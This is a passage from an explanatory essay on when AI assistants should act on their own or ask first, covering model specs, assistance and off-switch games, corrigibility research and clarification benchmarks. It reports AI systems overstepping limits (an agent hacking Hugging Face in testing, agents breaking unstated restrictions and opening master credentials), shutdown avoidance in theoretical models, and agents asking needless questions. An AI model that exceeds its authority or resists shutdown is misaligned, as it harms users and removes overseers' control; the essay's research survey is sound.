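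OpenAI's answer is that the model should consider how the user might respond to information they lack or to a chance to think again, and should raise such points when appropriate. It may suggest that someone will regret an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision already made. Thirty trips that all ended with the last nonstop home would be good evidence of what the Denver traveller wants, but not an instruction to buy that ticket.

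OpenAI's Model Spec gives examples of when a model should act on what it knows about a user and when it should ask first. In one, a user asks for chicken pad thai from a nearby restaurant for under $20, and the model has access to an old order in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. The model should find a restaurant, then ask whether to add a note about the allergy before ordering. Ordering without mentioning the allergy would be wrong, and so would adding the note without asking, because the user never told the model about the allergy directly. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes another of the Spec's examples, in which a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may assume that predictable hours still matter to the user, as they once said, if it states the assumption and lets them correct it.

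These two answers fit the expected-value rule fairly well. An allergic reaction is so much worse than an interruption that even a small chance of one justifies a question. A wrong assumption in a comparison of job offers does little harm as long as the user can see it, so the model can go ahead. Mowshowitz complains, though, that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about difficult cases. When someone has a severe peanut allergy, the decision to ask is easy. A more useful example would have been a traveller who probably wants a $400 ticket but can't answer until after it has sold out.

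The update also moved a principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of authority, which only OpenAI can set, to the user level. Users can explicitly override principles at that level, so they now have more say in how careful the system is.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgment and less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic does give some direct advice on when to stop and ask. It warns that waiting for human input during a long autonomous task can waste a lot of time, and asks Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as posing a question and continuing with other work, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. It also asks Claude to be especially careful with destructive actions,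 and says that a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec.

### When a system sets its own authority

The main objection to an adaptive system is that it estimates the numbers that determine its own authority. If the assistant puts the chance that the traveller wants a ticket at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.8, it buys the ticket instead of asking first.

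This could happen gradually without anyone intending it. Suppose the assistant counts every booking the traveller doesn't cancel as one she wanted, including some she would have declined if asked but found too much trouble to reverse. The assistant's estimate of p goes up, so it asks less often and receives fewer of the answers that might have corrected the estimate.

Charles Billings and David Woods were worried about a loss of control in aviation as early as 1994. In a passage that Prinzel quotes, they call adaptive automation, as it then stood, a "potentially serious threat" to the authority pilots need to fulfil their responsibility for safety. The traveller has the same problem on a smaller scale, because she pays for the ticket no matter who decided to buy it.

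A capable agent may also go beyond limits set by others. According to CNA, an autonomous AI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and the new Model Spec followed growing scrutiny of AI alignment after OpenAI disclosed the hack. The incident makes it hard to assume that a system pursuing a goal will stay within its authority, although that agent wasn't choosing between collaboration modes. The Model Spec now includes a note that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly.

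Advocates of adaptive systems can reply that increasing a system's authority needs a different rule from reducing it. A system could reduce its own authority freely, for example by going from booking to asking, but need the person's consent to increase it. If it overestimated p, it would then ask for more authority instead of making a purchase. Wrongly reducing its authority would usually lead only to an unnecessary question. Claude Code already follows a similar rule: it goes back to asking after its checking model has blocked several actions, but offers the switch to auto mode as an option for the user to pick.

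Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes two examples from the Model Spec. In the first, a model allowed to pay a supplier's regular invoices of under $5,000 must still stop if something is wrong with the bank details. In the second, the model should propose definite terms before booking a business trip to London, with a budget capped at $4,000 and 24 hours to finish the job. It must then stay within those terms even if going outside them would serve the user's interests.

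To apply the asymmetric rule, a designer has to define what counts as an increase in autonomy. Setting a budget doesn't always give the assistant permission to buy. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, on OpenAI's proactive assistants, warns that someone who sets aside $100 for a coffee maker doesn't necessarily want one to arrive the next day. Telling the person less is also an increase, since an assistant that stops reporting its bookings moves from level 7 to level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale even though it gains no new power to act. But if the assistant needed consent even to show three flights instead of eleven, the traveller would soon approve everything by reflex. It might be enough to require consent before the assistant can spend, send, delete or stop reporting things on its own.

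Reducing a system's authority isn't always safe either. An autopilot that disengages unexpectedly reduces its own authority, and so does a car that hands control to a driver who isn't watching the road. If the travel assistant gives up the traveller's old seat and then stops to ask about the new one, she is worse off than if it had never started. A system that is free to reduce its own authority therefore has to leave things in a state that the person can take over.

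Users can also consent hastily. In another Model Spec example, a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, then asks for a lava cake. The model should check first, but comply if the user says to order it anyway. Clubic adds that the model should not check if the order is cupcakes for a child's class. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, with at least considerable friction before they can undo the earlier rule. The same friction on a spending limit would protect the traveller from carelessly agreeing to raise it, but would slow her down when she had a good reason to raise it quickly.

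The most serious problem with requiring consent is that it gives up much of what made adaptive systems attractive. A person who is too busy to ask for help is usually too busy to agree to it. At ten past two, with a 0.95 chance that the traveller wants the ticket, booking it is worth 0.8, but an assistant that needs her consent has to forgo the booking.

She can get some of this back by consenting in advance. If she tells the assistant in the morning that it may spend up to $500 on a flight home when it can't reach her, it can switch modes on its own within that limit. Feigh and colleagues describe a related military engineering scheme from the 1980s, by Barnes and Grossman, in which "emergency logic" lets the automation take control without the operator's consent, while "executive logic" requires approval. The scheme suits an aircraft whose designers can list the emergencies beforehand,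 such as the detection of enemy radar, and whose pilots can train for them. The traveller has to guess what might go wrong, and if she doesn't think of a cancelled flight, she won't set a spending limit for one.

A ceiling also needs enforcement that doesn't rely on the judgment of the system it limits. According to Tom's Guide, purchases through ChatGPT Wallet require the user's approval and a biometric check. But the assistant can also make approved purchases with cards saved on shops' own websites, so the article recommends giving it one written rule that covers every payment method. Unlike that rule, the biometric check doesn't depend on the model's compliance, because the model can't supply the user's fingerprint.

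## The case for deriving the mode from uncertainty about the person's goals

A designer may have to add many things to an adaptive system, including the fingerprint check, triggers, thresholds, spending limits and rules about consent. On the view that nobody should choose the mode, most of these are unnecessary. A system that aims only to satisfy a person's goals, and is uncertain what they are, should already have reason to ask, watch, act or hand over as the situation requires.

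Suppose the Denver traveller's assistant doesn't know whether she would rather get home tonight or stay and see her friend. As before, it should ask if she is at the gate, and book if she is in a meeting and thirty earlier trips all point to the same flight. If she has started looking at hotels, it should wait and learn what she wants by watching. If someone has to ring the friend, it should leave the call to the traveller, who will do it better. An observer might call these four collaboration modes, although nobody has programmed the modes or a rule for switching between them.

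### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a mathematical model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has these parts:

| Part of the game | For the traveller |
| --- | --- |
| Two players, a person and a machine | She and her assistant |
| A set of states, s | Which seats are left and which tickets she holds |
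| A set of actions for each player | She can search, reply or cancel; the assistant can search, ask or book |
| Probabilities for how actions change the state | Booking will probably secure the seat |
| A goal, θ, that only the person can see | Whether she wants to be home tonight, and what she would pay |
| Starting probabilities for the state and the goal | What her earlier trips suggest |
| One reward for both players, which depends on θ | How well things turn out for her |

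(A discount factor can also make later rewards count for less.)

Because the reward is shared, the machine does well only if the person does. If she wants coffee, the machine should get her some, but it should not start wanting coffee itself. A machine rewarded according to her ratings could gain by fooling her into rating it well, but in an assistance game a bad flight is a bad result even if she is pleased with it at the time.

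Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is a best pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about the goal, so the mode doesn't have to be specified separately. A change of mode is just a change in the machine's best action, such as from asking to booking, which may happen if the seat sells or the belief shifts.

An older plan was to learn the goal first and then act on it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive version that researchers once considered, which was to infer a reward function representing human values from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise that function. The inference step is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it normally assumes that the people in the record were just doing their tasks.

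People who know that a machine is learning from them have reason to behave differently. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items of stationery, and then a robot that has watched her makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.54 to her and a staple 0.46. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.08. The robot learns only that she prefers paperclips. If it initially considered every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, it now estimates a paperclip's value at 0.75 and makes 90 of them, which are worth 48.6 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.08 less, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her, 1.4 more than the 90 paperclips.

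A demonstration is a clumsy way to convey this, and she has to give it in advance. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* points out that people usually supply rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when they know least about what would help the machine. In an assistance game, she can teach throughout the task, and the machine can be useful before it knows her goal. For example, the travel assistant could add her to a free standby list for the evening flight, which helps if she wants to go home and does no harm if she doesn't.

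### Why the machine would let someone stop it

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent people from switching it off because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason.

In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot is uncertain about it. The robot can act at once or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or press the off switch. For the travel assistant, these options are booking the ticket, doing nothing, and proposing the ticket and waiting for a reply.

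Without the person, the robot's best policy is to act if E[U], the expected value of U, is positive and otherwise switch off, which is worth max(E[U], 0). If the robot defers to someone who judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. It is strictly greater if the robot assigns nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of U.

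With the payoffs from the earlier act-or-ask example, U is 1 if the traveller wants the ticket and −3 if she doesn't. If there is a 95% chance that she wants it, acting is worth 0.80, as before, while deferring is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

The assistant should defer even though it is nearly sure she wants the ticket. Deferring gains 0.15 by avoiding a purchase she would have refused. This calculation leaves out the penalty for asking. The earlier penalty of 0.2 would exceed the gain and make booking the better choice.

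The result also depends on her refusal being informative. If she allowed 95% of proposals at random, deferring would be worth 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and the assistant would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such an off switch to a lightning strike, which stops the robot but gives it no information about what the person wants.

Real people fall somewhere in between. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether or not she wants the ticket, then deferring is worth

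0.95(1 − e) − 0.15e = 0.95 − 1.1e

which beats 0.80 only while e is below about 0.14. Most of the loss comes from refusing tickets she wanted (0.95e) rather than approving ones she didn't (0.15e). If she carelessly approved everything, deferring would be worth 0.80, the same as acting, so approval fatigue makes the question pointless but does no further harm unless asking has a cost. A traveller who hastily declines good flights gives the assistant more reason to bypass her.

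The paper on the off-switch game gives a general formula for cases where the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve. The advantage of deferring is

σ² × (how sharply her chance of allowing the action rises with U) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

where μ is the mean of the robot's belief and σ² its variance. More uncertainty favours deferring, and so does a person whose decisions closely follow what is good for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

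One limitation is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. An assistant that could learn as much from the traveller's messages as from her answer would have much less reason to leave the decision to her.

### When the uncertainty runs out

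Deference that comes from uncertainty fades as the machine learns. Keeping the same payoffs, the figures change like this:

| Chance that she wants the ticket | Acting | Deferring, if she never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 43% |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 14% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 3% |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.3% |

At 99.9%, the assistant should overrule anyone who makes more than about three mistakes in a thousand, which is nearly everyone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) likewise finds that if people reason imperfectly, an AI system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they value.

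Defenders of assistance games can reply that a machine should defer less when it has good evidence. An assistant that still asked about the last nonstop after thirty identical trips would be a nuisance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has the right destination and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

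An overconfident machine would treat an adult as the car treats the toddler. A designer can't solve this problem just by making the machine doubt everything. In the paper's simulations, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. Extra uncertainty makes it easier to stop but less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from, as a general-purpose assistant does.

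Another reply is that even if the machine knows the person's goal exactly, she may know something about the world that it doesn't. The traveller's assistant might be certain that she wants to be home tonight but not know that her colleague has offered her a ride. If it allows for the possibility that it is missing such facts, it should still defer to her.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, at each of which the AI either acts autonomously or asks for oversight. The AI's incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned rather than from built-in uncertainty about the human's rewards, so it may keep deferring even when it is sure of the goal. But someone has to design rewards that make asking worthwhile, which brings back some of the choices that assistance games were meant to avoid.

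### When the true goal is missing

The more serious danger is that the assistant becomes confident in something false. Suppose it considers only two possible goals, getting home as cheaply as possible and getting home as early as possible. The traveller would rather stay in Denver, so she cancels the cheap connection it booked. The assistant can only conclude that she wants to get home early. Her correction has made it more confident in the wrong goal, and it buys the nonstop.

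*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a mistake in an AI system's reward function can defeat the off switch. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) In Carey's example, the system chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. The person can advise the system which route to take. One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function and evaluates the −50 as +54.

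The faulty system takes the risky route regardless of the advice. In 5% of cases, the system is faulty and the risky route is disastrous, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so playing is worse than not playing, whatever the person does.

Adding an ordinary off switch doesn't help. The faulty system is still uncertain about the person's preferences, but it calculates a gain of either 2 or 54 from carrying on and nothing from stopping. Carrying on is better in both cases, so no information it could get from an order to stop would change its decision. The system's uncertainty protects the person only if it covers what the designer got wrong.

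The person can do much better if the designer hard-codes the system to obey the shutdown order. The person then advises the safe route, orders a shutdown if the system takes the risky one, and averages 0.9. But a faulty system will avoid the place where the switch works if it can. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers its reward, but fails if doing so slightly raises it.

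Carey therefore wants a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, attached to a system that has no incentive to remove it, even if much else in the system is wrong. Carey thinks assistance games could accommodate this but doesn't show how. Advocates of choosing modes in advance recommend fixed limits of this kind. De Peuter and Kaski fix more of the collaboration in advance in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*. Their assistant also isn't told explicitly what the person wants, but it only gives advice, and the person remains the main decision-maker.

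Another safeguard is for the system to check its own model of the person. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the system obeys for a trial period, then acts on its own only if its model would have predicted the person's instructions accurately. This catches many errors, but it fails when the system can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. In that case, the system will predict the person's choices perfectly, then keep doing the bad action.

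### Reading actions as messages

A machine with the right list of goals can also go wrong if it takes people's actions too literally. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) study a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and each will add one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

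Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief in the first shape, and the person places a block at the side. Someone who wanted the first shape would certainly do that, while someone who wanted the second and ignored the robot would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief in the first shape rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

which is still below a half, so it puts its block on top and completes the second shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have placed its block at the side, with the same result. A person who wants the first shape therefore can't get it, however carefully they choose.

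Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is a robot that expects people to choose actions partly for what they convey. A person who wanted the second shape could have made that unmistakable by placing their block on top. The robot therefore interprets a block at the side as a request for the first shape, and the person can get either shape whatever the robot believed at the start.

This works as long as people follow the convention. If they ignore the robot and place blocks as they please, those who want the second shape will start at the side half the time, and the robot will misread them. With the same 20% and 80% split, it would build the wrong shape 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the literal robot. Lazarski and Fisac respond that such a robot gives people more control over the result, however accurate its model of them is. That seems right for someone who has learned the convention, but it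 is less reassuring for a first-time user.

### Making the calculation feasible

Even with a good model of the person, a machine in an assistance game has to find its best strategy by planning over everything the person might want and everything the machine might learn. Games in which several players each have private information are generally very hard to solve, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an assistance game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see part of the situation. Large POMDPs are still impractical to solve exactly.

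*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the difficulty exponentially by using the fact that the person already knows the goal. Its method also no longer requires the person to be perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fisac's method finds an exact solution for games in which each goal has its own signal and the person can send it without penalty. It takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions for each player. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the two players repeat many times.

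The other approach is to settle for a good approximation. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tried this in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A player tries to build a particular house from a transparent blueprint that the assistant can't see. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types including air, and allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The player and the assistant both gain a point when either correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either makes a mistake.

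PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost points. Its basic version built 0% of the house, and its best modified version built 7%. AssistanceZero is based on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. It trains a neural network to predict both the goal and the player's next action, then uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. The AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house.

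The assistant needed a simulated player to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight simulated players. Those trained only to score points were far too skilled, completing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. The researchers chose one that imitated the recordings and also did some planning. It completed 26%.

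They then compared the result with assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a chatbot. One predicted what a player would do next, and another was trained further to imitate an expert human helper. The first two columns of figures come from games with the simulated player, and the ratings come from a study with 16 people.

| Assistant | Blocks the player placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness rating out of 5 |
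| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 245 | | |
| Predicts the player | 240 | 2.3% | |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| Trained in an assistance game | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | | | 4.0 |

Each of the 16 participants built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of the three rated helpers. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone.

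Some of the assistant's behaviour looks like a change of mode, although nobody programmed it to have separate modes. When a player outlined the foundation, the assistant dug it out. It inferred the shape of a roof and finished it while the player worked elsewhere. When it had built some walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

But the assistant could only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, so it couldn't ask a question or propose a plan. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a machine can help before it has identified the goal and can learn from corrections, but it doesn't test whether the machine would ask at the right times. Mistakes were also easier to undo than, for example, buying a non-refundable ticket, because a player could remove a wrong block in one action.

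### From blocks to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues outlined how to do the same with language models. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant's reward would depend on the whole conversation, so it would have an incentive to ask questions.

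*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to existing language models without retraining them. Its method, REVOIR, has the model list several things the user might mean and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. The model then drafts some questions, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how much each answer would improve its eventual action. It asks a question only if the estimated improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

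REVOIR was tested on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% of the preferences of people it had not seen before, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask about them, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

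A second test, on ambiguous questions, is more relevant to whether modes need to be programmed. In one version, the conversation ended when the assistant answered, and in the other, a simulated user could correct a wrong answer. With a small model, REVOIR asked less when corrections were possible and needed fewer questions and corrections overall, while the other methods needed more. REVOIR in effect switched from asking first to acting and accepting correction, because it calculated that a question would add little.

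Nguyen-Hien and colleagues still need the user to set the penalty for asking a question, much as LookOut let users enter their own values. This control is more flexible than a menu of modes, but the user still has to choose how much to delegate. The method also looks only one step ahead, and it had to ask all its questions before starting to cook. A real assistant might need to start searching for flights before it could tell which question was worth asking.

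Other researchers train the model itself. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), one model plays a user with a hidden intention, while the other learns when to answer, when to ask a clarifying question and when to give several answers for the user to choose from. Giving several answers helps a traveller who can't reply yet but will glance at her phone between meetings.

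All this depends on simulated users who resemble real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that an assistant trained with a model playing the user may learn to handle only a narrow range of conversations and then fail with people. The Minecraft players who built houses too quickly were an early example of this problem. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also trains an assistant on simulated conversations, created by withholding parts of a complete request. But it then tests the assistant with real users and measures the quality of the work and the burden on them.

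### Helping without guessing the goal

If a wrong guess about a person's goals is dangerous, a machine might do better not to guess. *AvE* (2020) proposes instead increasing the person's ability to control what happens, which researchers call empowerment. The machine then doesn't need a list of possible goals, which could omit the true one.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this to writing code. The assistant completes text as long as a language model rates the continuation as predictable enough, then stops. The programmer makes the design decisions without having to write the boilerplate. The division of work changes from line to line, again without a mode setting. In the traveller's case, the assistant might enter her name and passport number and leave the choice of flight to her.

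A predictable decision can still be important. After thirty trips that all ended with the last nonstop home, an assistant could predict her choice of flight about as well as her passport number. If it filled in whatever it could predict, it would select the nonstop even on the one evening she wanted to stay.

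## Whether a system can judge a person's situation and goals

An assistant that selects the nonstop on the one evening the traveller wants to stay in Denver has misjudged her goal. Any system that decides for itself when to act and when to involve a person can make this mistake, whether it relies on programmed triggers or on its own uncertainty about what she wants. It can also understand her goal and misjudge something else. Choosing a mode well takes at least five judgements:

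| What the system has to judge | For the Denver traveller |
| --- | --- |
| What the person wants | Whether she would rather be home tonight or see her friend |
| What they have authorised | Whether "get me home tonight" covers a $900 fare |
| How able and busy they are | Whether she can answer before the seat sells, and knows enough to choose |
| How costly an error would be | Whether the airline would refund the ticket |
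| How likely the system is to be wrong | Whether it is right 95% of the time when it is 95% confident |

An assistant could get the first four right and still buy a seat for the wrong day, because it was too sure it had read the booking page correctly.

Most of the recent evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. Several test whether agents ask for clarification when a request leaves something out and proceed when it is clear. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the scores are better evidence of which judgements are hard than of how well the best current systems perform.

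### Inferring what someone wants, or asking

An assistant can learn what a person wants from records of what they have done, or by asking. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents choose the right method. The benchmark has 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The phone belongs to a fictional user, Jordan Avery, and the agent can read a history of 3,051 things Jordan has done. One request is "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The history shows which restaurant Jordan means, but the agent has to ask for the time and the number of people. A language model plays Jordan and answers only what the agent asks.

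The best of the seven agents, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right in only 47.7% of the tasks. It met 76% of the requirements it could infer from the history and 51% of those it had to ask about. It asked for 44% of the details that only Jordan knew, while the other six asked for 11–26%. Between 23% and 40% of the agents' questions were needless, because the answer was in the history, had no bearing on the task, or had already come up. When the researchers added a separate clarification phase, agents asked more of the right questions and completed more tasks, but a larger share of their questions was needless.

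The inference score may overstate how well a system would infer a real person's preferences. Wherever Jordan's history gave weak or mixed evidence of a preference, the researchers edited it until the preference was clear, and real people leave messier records. The benchmark does include ten tasks in which the user's habits have changed, for example from window seats to aisle seats, and an agent that just picks the most common past choice gets these wrong.

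Missing information also accounts for much of the difficulty in Chen, Trivedi and colleagues' *AppWorld-UL* (2026). Its 516 tasks use simulated versions of everyday apps, and each requires the agent to clarify a request, report that it is impossible, get approval, or do some combination of these. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 48.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 41.8%, but completed 78.1% of the tasks when the researchers gave it all the user's information at the start. When the simulated user refused to tell it anything, it completed 12.8%. (The 41.8% is on a slightly stricter measure, which also requires the agent to have asked every necessary question.)

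Agents can't ask all their questions at the start, because some gaps appear only once the work is under way. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) puts three to five obstacles into each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without knowing how quick they must be. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions that addressed 61% of the obstacles when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. The four models tested solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had complete information, but 5–39% when they had to notice the gaps and ask.

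The table compares how the models asked questions in Ning and colleagues' phone tasks and in Trinh and colleagues' database and programming tasks.

| Tasks | Model | Necessary questions it asked | Its questions that were needless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone | Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 34% |
| Phone | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 23% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 46% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 64% |
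| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 74% |
| Programming | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 53% |

A question counts as "needless" here if it isn't on the researchers' list, even if it is sensible, so Chen and colleagues leave needless questions out of their main score. They report that 9–20% of questions were needless when agents completed a task, compared with 53–60% when they failed. Agents that asked many needless questions were therefore not making up for it by also finding the relevant ones.

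Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 24% of what it needed to know in one benchmark and 59% in another, so a model's readiness to ask can vary. Some of the variation comes from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on tasks with vague or missing instructions. DeepSeek's V4 Pro asked a question in 47% of its runs in one harness and 3% in another. A company can therefore change how often a model consults users by changing the harness, even if the model and its settings stay the same.

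An agent can also state an assumption and proceed, rather than ask or guess silently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that research a question and write a long answer, distinguishes agents that do this from those that ask and those that show no sign of noticing that information is missing. If an assistant reports "I assumed you wanted to be home tonight", the traveller can correct the assumption. A benchmark that only counts questions would score this the same as a silent guess.

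### Training a model to ask

Language models may ask too few questions because, as *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out, they are trained mainly to answer questions, not to work out when to ask one. Telling them to ask doesn't fix this. In the experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models given such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

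Li, Wu and Meng therefore reward the two skills, how to ask and when to ask, separately. A question earns a larger reward if the user's reply makes the correct answer look much more probable than it did without the reply. The method teaches the model when to ask by adding a reward or penalty at the end that depends on whether the request was ambiguous.

Trinh and colleagues used a simpler scheme to train Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model. Each question earned 0.3 points if it addressed an obstacle and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated. The model also earned a final reward equal to the share of obstacles it had found. After training on 120 tasks of one kind, it was tested on 30 new tasks. It asked more of the necessary questions and fewer needless ones, and it solved more of the tasks. Training on databases also improved its questions in programming, and vice versa. This suggests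 that noticing a gap is partly a general skill, although the evidence comes from one model and small test sets.

The points also determine when a question is worth asking. If q is the chance that a question is relevant, the expected points for asking are 0.3q − 0.1(1 − q), which is positive when q is above 25%. The final reward lowers that threshold. The penalty for an irrelevant question is the same however busy the person is, so a model trained this way may learn to recognise when information is missing without learning whether it is a good moment to ask.

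Some researchers have started to consider what questions demand of the person. *LHAW* (2026) varies how burdensome the agent assumes a question to be, and measures how much each question improves the result. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines which questions users can answer and which information a software agent needs. It warns that extra questions can waste people's effort without improving the work, partly because the replies give the model irrelevant material to process. The traveller can easily say whether she wants to go home tonight, but if the assistant asks which fare class she prefers, she may pick one at random.

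### What the person has authorised

Agents seem much worse at noticing missing permissions than missing goals. Huang and colleagues wrote a complete version of each of 48 tasks, then wrote other versions in which the goal, context or restrictions were vague or missing. They ran every version three times with each combination of model and harness, 20,160 runs in total.

| What the instructions left out | Runs in which the agent asked | Runs in which it finished the task | Runs in which it kept to the restrictions |
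| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| The goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Restrictions on what the agent may do | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

When the instructions left out the restrictions, agents finished as many tasks as they did with full instructions, but they hardly ever asked questions and broke the missing restrictions nearly every time.

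Scoring an agent on rules nobody told it is somewhat unfair, but a careful worker might have guessed some of them. In a task to create a storage area, agents that weren't told the restrictions opened a file of master credentials that fully instructed agents had managed without. Agents probably ask more questions about a missing goal than a missing restriction because only the missing goal stops them from finishing.

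Agents so rarely ask about restrictions that answering their questions would help little when restrictions are missing. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to every question the agents asked would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing.

Agents do far better when someone states the rule. They kept to the restrictions in 98.7% of the fully specified runs. Chen and colleagues' benchmark also supports this with its approval tasks, in which a user might tell the agent to check before buying if the price has gone up. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 61% of these tasks, compared with 50% of the tasks where it had to notice that a request was ambiguous. For Qwen 3.7 Max, the figures were 68% and 33%. The traveller would be wise to say "ask me above $500" instead of hoping that the assistant will see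 $900 as a lot.

Sometimes a person hasn't stated a rule but has said something relevant, and the system has to judge how far it extends. Claude Code's auto mode makes this judgement for each action that could do real harm, deciding whether the action is dangerous and, if so, whether the user authorised it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

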